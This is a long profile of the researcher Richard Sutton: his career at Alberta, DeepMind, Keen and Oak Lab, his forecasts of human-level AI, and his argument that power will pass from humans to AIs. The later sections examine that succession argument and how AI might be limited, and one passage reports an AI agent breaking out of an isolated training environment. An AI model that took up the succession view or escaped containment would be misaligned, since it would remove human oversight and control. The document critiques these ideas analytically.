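# Richard Sutton: his posts at Amii and Keen Technologies, his AGI forecasts and his case for AI succession

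## Who Richard Sutton is and where he has worked

Richard S. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. He and Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor, founded reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work. Outside his field, Sutton is at least as well known for his opinions about where AI is going. He expects researchers to build minds as intelligent as a person's, quite possibly within a couple of decades. He also expects most power to pass eventually from ordinary humans to AIs or to humans augmented with AI, and he thinks people should welcome this. That last opinion is a value judgement that needs its own defence, because someone could agree with his forecast and still think the outcome would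 be bad.

As of December 2026, Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta, the founder of the non-profit Openmind Research Institute and the co-founder of the company Oak Lab. As far as public sources show, he is also chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). He left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the game programmer John Carmack, in July 2026, though many profiles still list him there.

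### Reinforcement learning and the Turing Award

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. As it acts, it receives a reward, a number that marks how well it is doing. Nobody shows it the right action, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can in the long run. Sutton shared his wife's summary in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*: "if it feels good, do it, remember it, and do it again next time".

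Learning from reward is difficult because the reward often comes late. Suppose a cleaning robot with a low battery is in a hall. One door leads to the kitchen, which leads to the charger. The other leads to a cupboard, where the robot gets stuck and the trip ends. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 1, and everything else brings 0. The robot predicts the reward still to come from each room, starting with predictions of 0. After each move, it shifts the prediction for the room it just left halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and the prediction for the room it just entered.

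On the first successful trip, the move from hall to kitchen changes no predictions, because the kitchen's prediction is still 0. The next move reaches the charger and raises the kitchen's prediction to 0.5. On the second trip, the move into the kitchen raises the hall's prediction to 0.25 before any reward has arrived, and reaching the charger raises the kitchen's to 0.75. With each trip, the reward affects the prediction for a room one step further back. The cupboard's prediction stays at 0, so a robot that usually takes the door to the room with the higher prediction, and occasionally tries the other, will nearly always end up at its charger.

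In symbols, the correction is V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)], where V(s) is the prediction for the room just left, V(s′) is the prediction for the room just entered, r is the reward, and α sets the size of the correction, in this case one half. The full version also gives distant rewards less weight than near ones. The method is called temporal difference learning because the bracketed term compares predictions made at successive moments.

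When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced the Turing Award on 5 March 2025, it called this method the pair's foremost contribution (ACM 2025). The award also covers their wider work on the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning, which Barto and Sutton began in the early 1980s. They built on the mathematics of Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a partly random environment and collects reward at each step. Standard theory assumed that the agent knew the environment's rules in advance. Barto and Sutton dropped that assumption, which made the mathematics usable on a far wider range of problems. ACM also credits them with work on policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's rule for choosing actions directly, with agent designs that combine learning and planning, and with the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: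 An Introduction* (1998).

Most of the famous applications came decades later, after other researchers combined these algorithms with deep neural networks. The program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback in the second phase of training ChatGPT, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network first trained to predict human text. LLMs like ChatGPT therefore use Sutton's ideas, although he doubts that they will lead to full intelligence.

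### Alberta and DeepMind

Sutton took his first degree in psychology, at Stanford, before moving into computing. He began working with Barto at the University of Massachusetts in 1978 and worked at an AT&T research laboratory in New Jersey from 1998 to 2002. He moved to Alberta in 2003. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalled that he had been dying of cancer for some years, was in yet another remission, and decided that he might as well get another job. His field was also out of fashion at the time. At Alberta he founded the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab. One of his doctoral students, David Silver, later led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory.

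Sutton joined DeepMind in 2017, when he and his Alberta colleague Michael Bowling set up its office in Edmonton. In January 2023, after five and a half years, DeepMind announced that it would close the office, while its parent company, Alphabet, was cutting 12,000 jobs. Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind*, reported that the company offered to keep the researchers on if they moved to another of its offices. Sutton thought many of the 27 people at the Edmonton lab would stay in Alberta. He stayed, giving up his job with Google but keeping his professorship.

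Sutton told Snyder that DeepMind had lost more from the closure than the researchers had, and that inside the company "we weren't entirely our own masters". Google's interest had been moving towards LLMs, while he wanted to work on the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme that he, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski had published in 2022. The plan is about continual learning, in which a system's internal weights keep changing while it is in use.

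### Amii, and what his title there means

Amii is a research institute in Edmonton with close ties to the university. It is one of three national institutes in Canada's federal AI strategy, along with Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. It supports basic research, with particular strength in reinforcement learning, and helps put the results to practical use. Public money funds much of this work. In early 2023 the federal and Alberta governments and other funders provided C$30 million for Amii and the university to hire 20 new faculty members.

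Amii's chief executive is Cam Linke, a former student of Sutton's, and Joan Hertz chairs its board. Amii lists Sutton among its research fellows. The word "advisor" in his title seems accurate, since his activities there are those of a senior scholar. Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025) describes how he supervises students, argues with them over Diet Coke in the building's alcoves, and started the Tea Time Talks, a summer series of short lectures at which younger researchers try out unfinished ideas. He also holds a research chair there from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

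Sutton probably still holds his advisor's post at Amii in late 2026. Press reports of his leaving Keen mention no change at Amii, and he had held both positions for nearly three years, so leaving one gave him no obvious reason to leave the other. Amii's profile of him, *Richard S. Sutton*, still gives him the title, but this is weaker evidence because the profile also still lists him at Keen, so Amii can't have revised it very carefully since July.

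Sutton speaks for himself, not for Amii, on AI risk. He told BetaKit in March 2025 that "the doomers are out of line", and he argued against centralized control of AI in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026). Amii's own public language is blander. Its *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) lists "responsible AI" as one of the themes of Upper Bound, its annual conference. Amii did publish one of Sutton's talks as a "vision for superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability across most tasks, but research institutes routinely host talks by their fellows. Amii itself appears to have taken no position on whether AI will or should succeed humanity.

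### Openmind and Keen

After DeepMind, Sutton founded one venture and joined another within a few months. He announced the one he founded, a non-profit called Openmind, in May 2023 in the closing keynote of that year's Upper Bound. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) described it as a continuation of the closed DeepMind office's work. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* (Golob, 2023), he said its purpose was "to understand intelligence well enough to create it with technology". The team then consisted of Sutton and two former DeepMind colleagues, Melanie Marvin and Joseph Modayil.

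Openmind opened that November with C$4.8 million from the Canadian arm of Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The funding drew attention because Canada had restricted Huawei's work with universities in 2021. According to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*, the company could still deal with individual researchers, and Sutton runs Openmind separately from his university job. The institute publishes its work openly, neither side seeks intellectual property from it, and Openmind insists that Huawei has no influence on the research. More recently, Openmind has joined a Chinese company in a Beijing project that Sutton calls a robot kindergarten. Current robots tend to break, so the project aims to build ones sturdy enough to learn by physical trial and error for months.

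Carmack founded Keen, a commercial venture, in 2022 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly an AI with the full breadth of human abilities. He had been the lead programmer of the games *Doom* and *Quake* and later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus. Sutton dislikes the term AGI, and "human-level AI" is closer to his usual wording. He and Carmack announced their partnership at Amii on 25 September 2023, and Sutton kept all his Alberta posts. Keen then had five people and US$20 million, raised the year before from backers including Sequoia Capital, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the Shopify chief executive Tobi Lütke.

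Accounts of what the partners promised for 2030 vary. The strongest is Taproot Edmonton's headline, *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030*. Amii's announcement was more guarded, referring to "a genuine AI prototype by 2030" and to documenting "AGI signs of life", presumably early evidence that an approach works. Carmack gave the most concrete description in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (Snyder, 2023), where he spoke of a prototype at around that date with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. Sutton spoke only of fundamental algorithms that could feed into an intelligent program by then. Carmack also conceded that "we don't even have line of sight" to the goal, since researchers could not yet list the problems they had to solve. A toddler-level prototype would fall well short of an adult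 mind, so the 2030 target should not be read as a forecast of human-level AI.

Sutton called it "truly audacious" for so small a team to compete with companies spending billions. His partner, Carmack, said success could make him a trillionaire.

Keen's public work since then has been modest by comparison. At Upper Bound in 2025, Carmack presented a robot that plays a real Atari games console, watching the screen through a camera and working the joystick with a mechanical device. Researchers had long trained programs on simulated Atari games, which can be paused while the program chooses its move. On a physical console the game keeps running, and the camera and motors add delays and errors. Carmack argued that only an agent that copes with such problems will be robust. The experiment fits the interest he shares with Sutton in learning in real time, but it is a test bed and falls short of a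 toddler's abilities.

### Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former doctoral student of his who also worked at Keen, announced that they were leaving to found Oak Lab. The name echoes OaK, an agent design Sutton presented in 2025. The company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

Sutton appears to have left on good terms. He praised Carmack, and in his announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he stressed that both companies rely on reinforcement learning and on experience gathered while a system runs. The difference he named concerns deep learning, the standard way of training many-layered neural networks. He thinks present methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas", while others would keep adjusting them. A few days later he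 gave a more practical reason in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview with 金 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said his three years at the previous company had been a good experience, but an independent organisation would let the two of them concentrate on their own line of research.

Oak Lab is for profit. In the same interview, Sutton defended running it alongside Openmind, arguing that frontier research is expensive and a company can raise the money. He accepts that this will involve some secrecy and that Oak Lab will have to protect certain ideas with patents for a time, which Openmind has said it will not do. Fundraising was going well in July but was not complete. The founders plan to grow slowly, at first to no more than two or three handfuls of people, because everyone they hire has to share their view of the problem, and Javed said not everyone does.

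Their first research post addresses one of the weaknesses Sutton complains of. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that the usual training method responds to each error by adjusting all of a network's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Much of what an agent encounters in real life is noise, and the network learns the noise along with the pattern. Oak Lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, extends an older idea of Sutton's and learns which signals contribute to good predictions. In the founders' own tests, it found the real pattern where the usual method failed.

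The long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Today's leading models train in data centres that draw megawatts. Javed told Sequoia Capital, which was discussing an investment with the founders, that the target is impossible on current hardware because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

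Sutton backed him with a calculation. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that will need 20 watts in 2036 would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Over five years, the same pace brings only a tenfold gain, and the agent would have to run on 200 watts now. The calculation also assumes that energy efficiency will improve as fast as computing power has in the past. Javed believes that the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he gave no measurements.

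## When he expects human-level AI, and why

Since at least 2015, Sutton has put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50%. His estimate for 2030 has fallen from 25% to 10%, apparently only recently.

### The odds since 2015

The oldest figures come from Sutton's undated slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, which give a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never arrives. The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a talk of that title on 3 January 2015, which dates the slides. The 10% seems to allow for catastrophe more than for failure, because on another slide Sutton put the chance that human-level AI eventually arrives at about 90%, and the exception he named was humanity destroying itself first.

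In the abstract of a February 2016 lecture in Vancouver, Sutton wrote that superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well appear within our lifetimes. In March 2025, he repeated his 2015 odds of human-level AI to BetaKit, one in four by 2030 and 50/50 by 2040. That June he told an audience at the National University of Singapore (NUS) that super-intelligent agents would take several decades, and longer if they were to design and replicate things without prompting, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Superintelligence is a later milestone than human-level AI, so this longer timeline doesn't conflict with his 2040 odds.

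Sutton gave the lower figure in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, when someone at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference asked him when learning from experience would have its ChatGPT moment. He answered with what he called his standard forecast of when people will understand intelligence at a deep level, which 金 (2026), in *经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, reported as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040. In a press interview the same day, also published by 金, he gave a median of 2040 and said it could be ten years earlier or twenty years later, though the transcript attributes this estimate to the industry. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reported that he expected AGI to take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

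All three reports are in Chinese, and the 10% figure comes from one of them, so it could be an interpreter's error. The press interview makes an error less likely. If 2030 is the early end of the range of uncertainty, we should expect a low probability for that year.

Sutton's forecasts sometimes refer to creating human-level AI and sometimes to understanding intelligence. In 2015 he treated these as the same event, defining human-level AI as the point when people understand intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning*, a second-hand summary of an undated interview, applies the old 25% and 50% to understanding the fundamentals of intelligence, which suggests that he uses the two descriptions interchangeably. Even if he now separates them, he thinks understanding has to come first, so his odds of human-level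 AI by 2030 can't be higher than his odds of understanding intelligence by then. Either way, his probability of human-level AI by 2030 has fallen from 25% to at most 10%.

It would still be hard to say exactly when the forecast had come true, because Sutton's 2015 slides described intelligence as a matter of degree and in the eye of the beholder. But in Shanghai he suggested one sign to watch for, a general-purpose robot that learns a basic motor skill after a single experience.

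### What the odds imply

Sutton probably changed his mind between 2015 and 2025, even though he gave the same odds both times. The following calculation, which is not Sutton's, assumes that the chance of human-level AI arriving is the same in every year from 2015 to 2030. A 25% chance over those 15 years is then about 1.9% a year, because 0.981^15 is about 0.75.

By 2025, ten of the fifteen years had passed without human-level AI. The 2015 odds had implied a chance of about 17% that it would arrive in those ten years. Since it had not, the remaining probabilities should be rescaled. If p is the chance originally given to the years already past, the updated chance is (0.25 − p)/(1 − p) for 2030 and (0.50 − p)/(1 − p) for 2040, or about 9% and 39%. Sutton still said 25% and 50%, so he had implicitly moved towards earlier dates.

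He could avoid this conclusion if he had always assigned most of the probability to the later years. With p at 5%, the 2030 figure drops only to 21%, and with p at zero it doesn't drop at all. He has never published year-by-year probabilities, so this remains possible.

| Odds | By 2030 | By 2040 | In the 2030s, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in January 2015 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 2015 odds, updated to 2025 | 9% | 39% | 33% |
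| Stated in March 2025 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 2015 odds, updated to July 2026 | 6% | 38% | 33% |
| Stated in July 2026 | 10% | 50% | 44% |

The 2026 forecast is therefore less of a retreat than it looks. It is more pessimistic than what he said in 2025, but slightly more optimistic than his 2015 odds would be once updated for eleven and a half years without human-level AI. He also now gives human-level AI a 44% chance of arriving in the decade after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then, up from 33%.

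Sutton has not explained the change, but his other remarks that week suggest a reason. He told 金 that he was somewhat disappointed by the last eight years, in which the industry had concentrated on human data and neglected what AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had shown about learning from experience. He also expected learning from experience to be as widely accepted in another eight years as LLMs are now. Together, these views could explain why he lowered the odds for 2030 but not for 2040.

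### Cheap computing and the bitter lesson

His oldest reason for expecting human-level AI this century is the falling price of computation. The 2015 slides reproduce a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows the computing power $1,000 can buy doubling every 18 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about a thousand times as much in 2030 as in 2015, and about a hundred thousand times as much in 2040. BetaKit also linked his 2025 odds to cheaper computing.

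Sutton warned his Shanghai audience, however, against confusing computing power with intelligence, according to 新浪财经's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能（超冷静发言）* (2026). He connects the two in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". It argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems because this helps at first and is satisfying. In the long run, general methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems.

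The 2015 slides contain an early version, with four examples. Large-scale search beat human ideas in chess, and search by random sampling did the same in computer Go. Statistical learning from large amounts of data replaced hand-written rules in language processing, and deep learning on big data sets won at recognizing objects in images. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that researchers still need fancy algorithms, as long as these scale with computation.

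The lesson is weak support for 2040 in particular, because it is about which methods should win, not when. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, whether the lesson would hold after AGI, he replied that it was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

LLMs only partly fit the bitter lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, as it recommends, but they learn from what people have written. Sutton counts their early growth as an example of the lesson and expects them to become a counterexample once human text runs short. Rogers (2026), a researcher in language processing, also questions whether LLMs succeeded by doing without human knowledge, and calls that knowledge a loophole in the lesson.

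### His case against LLMs

Sutton admires LLMs as a scientific breakthrough in the use of language. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps 20 or 25 percent of intelligence, and he objects when people treat it as the whole. Three of his complaints about LLMs are relevant to his timeline because each is a reason to think that scaling them up won't produce a human-level mind.

The first concerns data. In his main speech in Shanghai, reported by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said that the industry had used up many of the best sources of human data. AI companies try to get round this with synthetic data, which is generated by programs, but he considers that a big mistake. His reason is the "big world hypothesis", which Javed, his Oak Lab co-founder, wrote up as a paper. According to the hypothesis, the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only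 because it contains many other agents, so any simulation leaves nearly everything out. Javed gave the example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out how such flight works before they could make useful synthetic data for the drone, whereas it could learn from its own flights without their help.

Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust for real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build each simulator and fix it whenever it differed from the road, and that an agent should do this for itself. His point about cost is fair, but it doesn't show that simulation fails, so Huang's objection still holds for problems valuable enough to justify paying the engineers.

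Sutton's second complaint is that LLMs lack a goal, so they have no test of whether their output is right. He told Patel that learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, teaches a system what a person would say, while a real model of the world would predict what will happen. Patel answered that one can ask an LLM how a user is likely to respond. Sutton granted that it will give an answer, but said it won't learn anything if the user does something else.

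That leads to the third complaint, that LLMs don't learn while in use, because their weights, or parameters, stay fixed after training. An LLM can use new information in its context window, the text it is processing, but Sutton wants the weights to change, because that is where a network forms new concepts. Javed pointed to one partial exception, the coding company Cursor, which updates the model behind its autocomplete tool from the behaviour of many users at once. He thinks this is inefficient for someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific.

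Updating on one person's experience is hard because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with two changes. The first gives each weight its own learned step size, the α in the formula for temporal difference learning. Most step sizes become tiny, which protects old knowledge, while a few stay large where change is useful. The second is continual backprop, an algorithm that he and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up their variety, which makes the network worse at learning new things. Continual backprop keeps adding new random units, and training determines which ones help.

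Neither change would fix an existing LLM. Javed said a system has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch.

### OaK

Sutton's alternative is OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design for an agent that builds its own concepts as it learns. The agent has four basic parts: perception, which sums up its situation; a policy, which chooses actions; a value function, which predicts future reward; and a transition model, which predicts the results of its actions. All four keep learning throughout the agent's life.

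What distinguishes OaK is the way it produces abstractions, in a cycle of five steps listed in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. The cleaning robot from the earlier example can illustrate them, supposing that the kitchen door is now sometimes shut:

1. **Feature construction.** The robot forms a new feature out of its raw sensations, for instance one that is active when the door is open.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that feature active, much as a baby tries to get a toy to make its sound again.
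3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way of behaving that solves the problem, along with a rule for when to stop. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a package an option.
4. **Model.** It learns what using the option leads to, such as which room it can then enter and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. **Planning.** It can now reason in large steps, "open the door, then go to the charger", without considering each turn of its wheels.

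New features can then combine older ones, and the cycle repeats with more abstract features. Sutton's example of a question for a mature model is whether taking a certain job would make you happy.

This is still mostly a plan. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said two pieces were missing, reliable continual learning and a way to generate new features from existing ones. He said the field had needed the first for 40 years, and that the lack of it was the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show.

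That history is a reason for caution about his hope of solving it within a couple of years. Continual deep learning is only the second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps, though he considers it almost the most important because it would make the later ones possible. A 10% chance by 2030 looks reasonable, perhaps generous, for a programme at this stage. Javed's timetable for Oak Lab's 20-watt target, which implies a date between 2031 and 2036, also depends on these algorithms.

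Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no existing system learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero is an obvious exception, since it learned models of board games and Atari games and planned by searching through them. Sutton half admitted that there might be an exception, and Javed narrowed the claim to systems that plan with abstractions they discovered themselves, which is easier to defend.

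### How the forecast holds up

In his 2015 slides, Sutton charted the steady improvement of Go programs since 2005 and extended the line to a computer world champion in 2025. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, little more than a year after the talk. The extrapolation was far too slow because a new method, combining search with deep neural networks, sped up progress. A single miss in a game with fixed rules is weak evidence about general intelligence, but Sutton's forecast of human-level AI could be wrong in the same way.

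In July 2026, according to 新浪财经, Sutton said that current AI models could not discover knowledge of their own. As a claim about current AI in general, this is wrong. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The models could not have copied either result, because nobody had written it down before.

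The narrower claim that supervised learning from human examples cannot make such discoveries by itself is still defensible. After the first phase of training, developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics was a special case. In mathematics, he said, a system can have the goal of finding a proof and the rules are known in advance, but the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. In Shanghai he even cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as evidence for learning from experience.

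This defence weakens another of Sutton's arguments. When Patel asked him why human text couldn't provide the starting point for learning from experience, Sutton replied that in practice, starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly because researchers became attached to it. But the successful systems in mathematics began as LLMs, so starting from human knowledge has now turned out very well in that field.

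Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, extended the point with an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, in which human data is like fossil fuel, limited but indispensable for getting from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo learned partly from human games and was already superhuman, though AlphaZero later did better without them. Similarly, the first AGI could start from human text even if later ones don't need it. Patel also thinks children learn much of their culture in a way closer to imitation than to trial and error. His example in the interview was Arctic seal hunting, because no one could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed about seal hunting but regards such learning as a thin layer on top of what people share with squirrels.

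In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices change what it sees next, whereas the next word of a training text is the same whatever the model guesses. One of Patel's arguments fails because of this difference, which is the one Sutton cares about. Patel describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning over a very short horizon, with each guess rewarded for its accuracy.

Patel concedes elsewhere that a model that learns only from whether its final answer was right gets about one bit of information from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and that people learn far more from each experience. He suggests that a model might learn to fine-tune itself on what it has just seen, and wouldn't be surprised if something like this nearly reproduced continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he was more sceptical about current methods, arguing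 that there would be little point in drilling models on one skill after another if a human-like learner were close. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then to build successors along Sutton's lines. If that is right, human-level AI could arrive before anyone understands intelligence in Sutton's sense, and Sutton's forecast would be too late for the event most people care about.

Two founders of DeepMind expect human-level AI much sooner than Sutton does. Shane Legg said in November 2026 that "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, was more likely than not before 2028. His provisional estimate was 65%. Sutton could accept that forecast and keep his own, since an LLM might meet Legg's definition without learning continually or forming its own abstractions.

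Demis Hassabis's forecast is harder to reconcile with Sutton's. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), he expects AGI in two to three years and sets a high standard for it, human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test" of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Patel had used nearly the same thought experiment, with a cut-off of 1900, to explain why Sutton doubts LLMs. Hassabis and Sutton therefore require similar abilities of AGI but disagree about how soon machines will have them. AGI in 2029 would not refute Sutton, though, because he gives it roughly a 10% chance of arriving that early.

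## Whether succession to AI is inevitable

Sutton predicts that most resources and power will eventually pass from ordinary humans to AIs, or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. This is what he means by succession. It could happen without death or violence, because owners and voters could hand over power gradually and welcome the help. People could go on living comfortably with little influence over world affairs, as citizens of small countries do.

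An AI that holds power on people's behalf is harder to classify. The manager of a pension fund controls far more money than any of its members, but their trustees can dismiss the manager. If AIs ran the banks and ministries on the same terms, they would make most of the decisions, but people could still take the power back, so succession would not have happened. It would happen once people lost that ability, even if they were still legally in charge.

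Including augmented humans makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. Sutton would be right even if a few million people with AI-enhanced minds came to run everything and no machine had any authority of its own.

In his 2015 slides, Sutton wrote that "conventional humans" would inevitably be less important. In August 2026, Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak Lab. Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all," and said he expected the world to become more exciting for them. He may not have changed his mind, since people can lose importance without becoming irrelevant, and an augmented human is not a conventional one. The slides are probably the better guide to his prediction, because in 2026 he was talking to people he hoped would invest in his company.

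### The four premises

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument in September 2025:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

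Patel accepted all four, and the conclusion too, but he could have pressed Sutton harder on the lack of a world government. That lack removes one obvious way of preventing succession, but doesn't by itself give a reason to expect it. Even that holds only if no world government forms while succession can still be prevented, and Sutton said only that there is none now.

The premise that researchers will work out intelligence is easier to accept. Sutton argued in 2015 that if people are biological machines, someone will eventually reverse-engineer them. Even so, he gave human-level AI only about a 90% chance of ever arriving. The argument could hold without this premise, because power could also pass to LLMs if they became superintelligent before anyone understood intelligence in Sutton's sense.

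There is also no obvious technical reason for progress to stop at the human level, so if developers stop there, it will be because people decided that they should. Engineers can use materials that evolution never had, and they can test designs much faster. Hendrycks (2023) adds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up by the same factor would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation.

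### Could people agree to stop?

Sutton thought in 2015 that nobody was likely to forbid or control AI successfully, because there was "too much value, too many independent actors". But a ban on superintelligence would require the countries and companies able to build it to agree on that one point. They would not need a world government or a shared view of how the world should be run.

Rival states have agreed to limit a dangerous technology before. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine had them.

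The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, but a limit on superintelligence would have to bind those in the lead, so the treaty is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did require the leading powers to disarm, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. If even one party broke a limit on superintelligence, that might be enough to bring about the succession Sutton considers inevitable.

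UN Secretary-General António Guterres offered other precedents in a speech to the Security Council in November 2026. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The rules in those industries let them carry on safely. Similar rules might make superintelligence less dangerous, but they wouldn't stop it from being built.

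The day before, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres had asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say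 where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Some evidence suggests that developers will hold back even to their own disadvantage. OpenAI said it paused work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment in September. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

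These delays are short, though, and not every company wants them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that some executives favour a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. The agreement that several chief executives signed with President Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

Even if every company accepted OpenAI's proposal, AI might not stay at the human level. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but their limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. If people increased their abilities by augmenting themselves with AI, that would lead to succession by augmented humans, which Sutton also predicts.

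Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, support some limits on AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AIs owning assets, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces the benefits of AI, the more people gain by evading it. A country that gives up some of those benefits to keep its citizens in charge may also fall behind countries that don't.

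Sutton's own research could make a ban even harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre that draws megawatts, but if Oak Lab achieves its 20-watt target, they would have to find a machine that uses less electricity than an old-fashioned light bulb. A ban is therefore more feasible now than it will be if he succeeds.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The best evidence that greater intelligence brings power comes from comparing species. Hendrycks points out that humans are physically weaker than many animals, yet the survival of tigers and gorillas now depends on us.

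Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely connected. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians decided where to drop it. Rulers have owed their positions to birth, votes, money and armies at least as often as to unusual intelligence. Clever people have advantages, and well-organized groups can outthink any of their members, but neither fact puts the cleverest in charge. Sutton could answer, perhaps rightly, that the gap between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the one between a person and a superintelligence. But people are designing AI and have a chance to make it want to serve them, which gorillas never had with humans.

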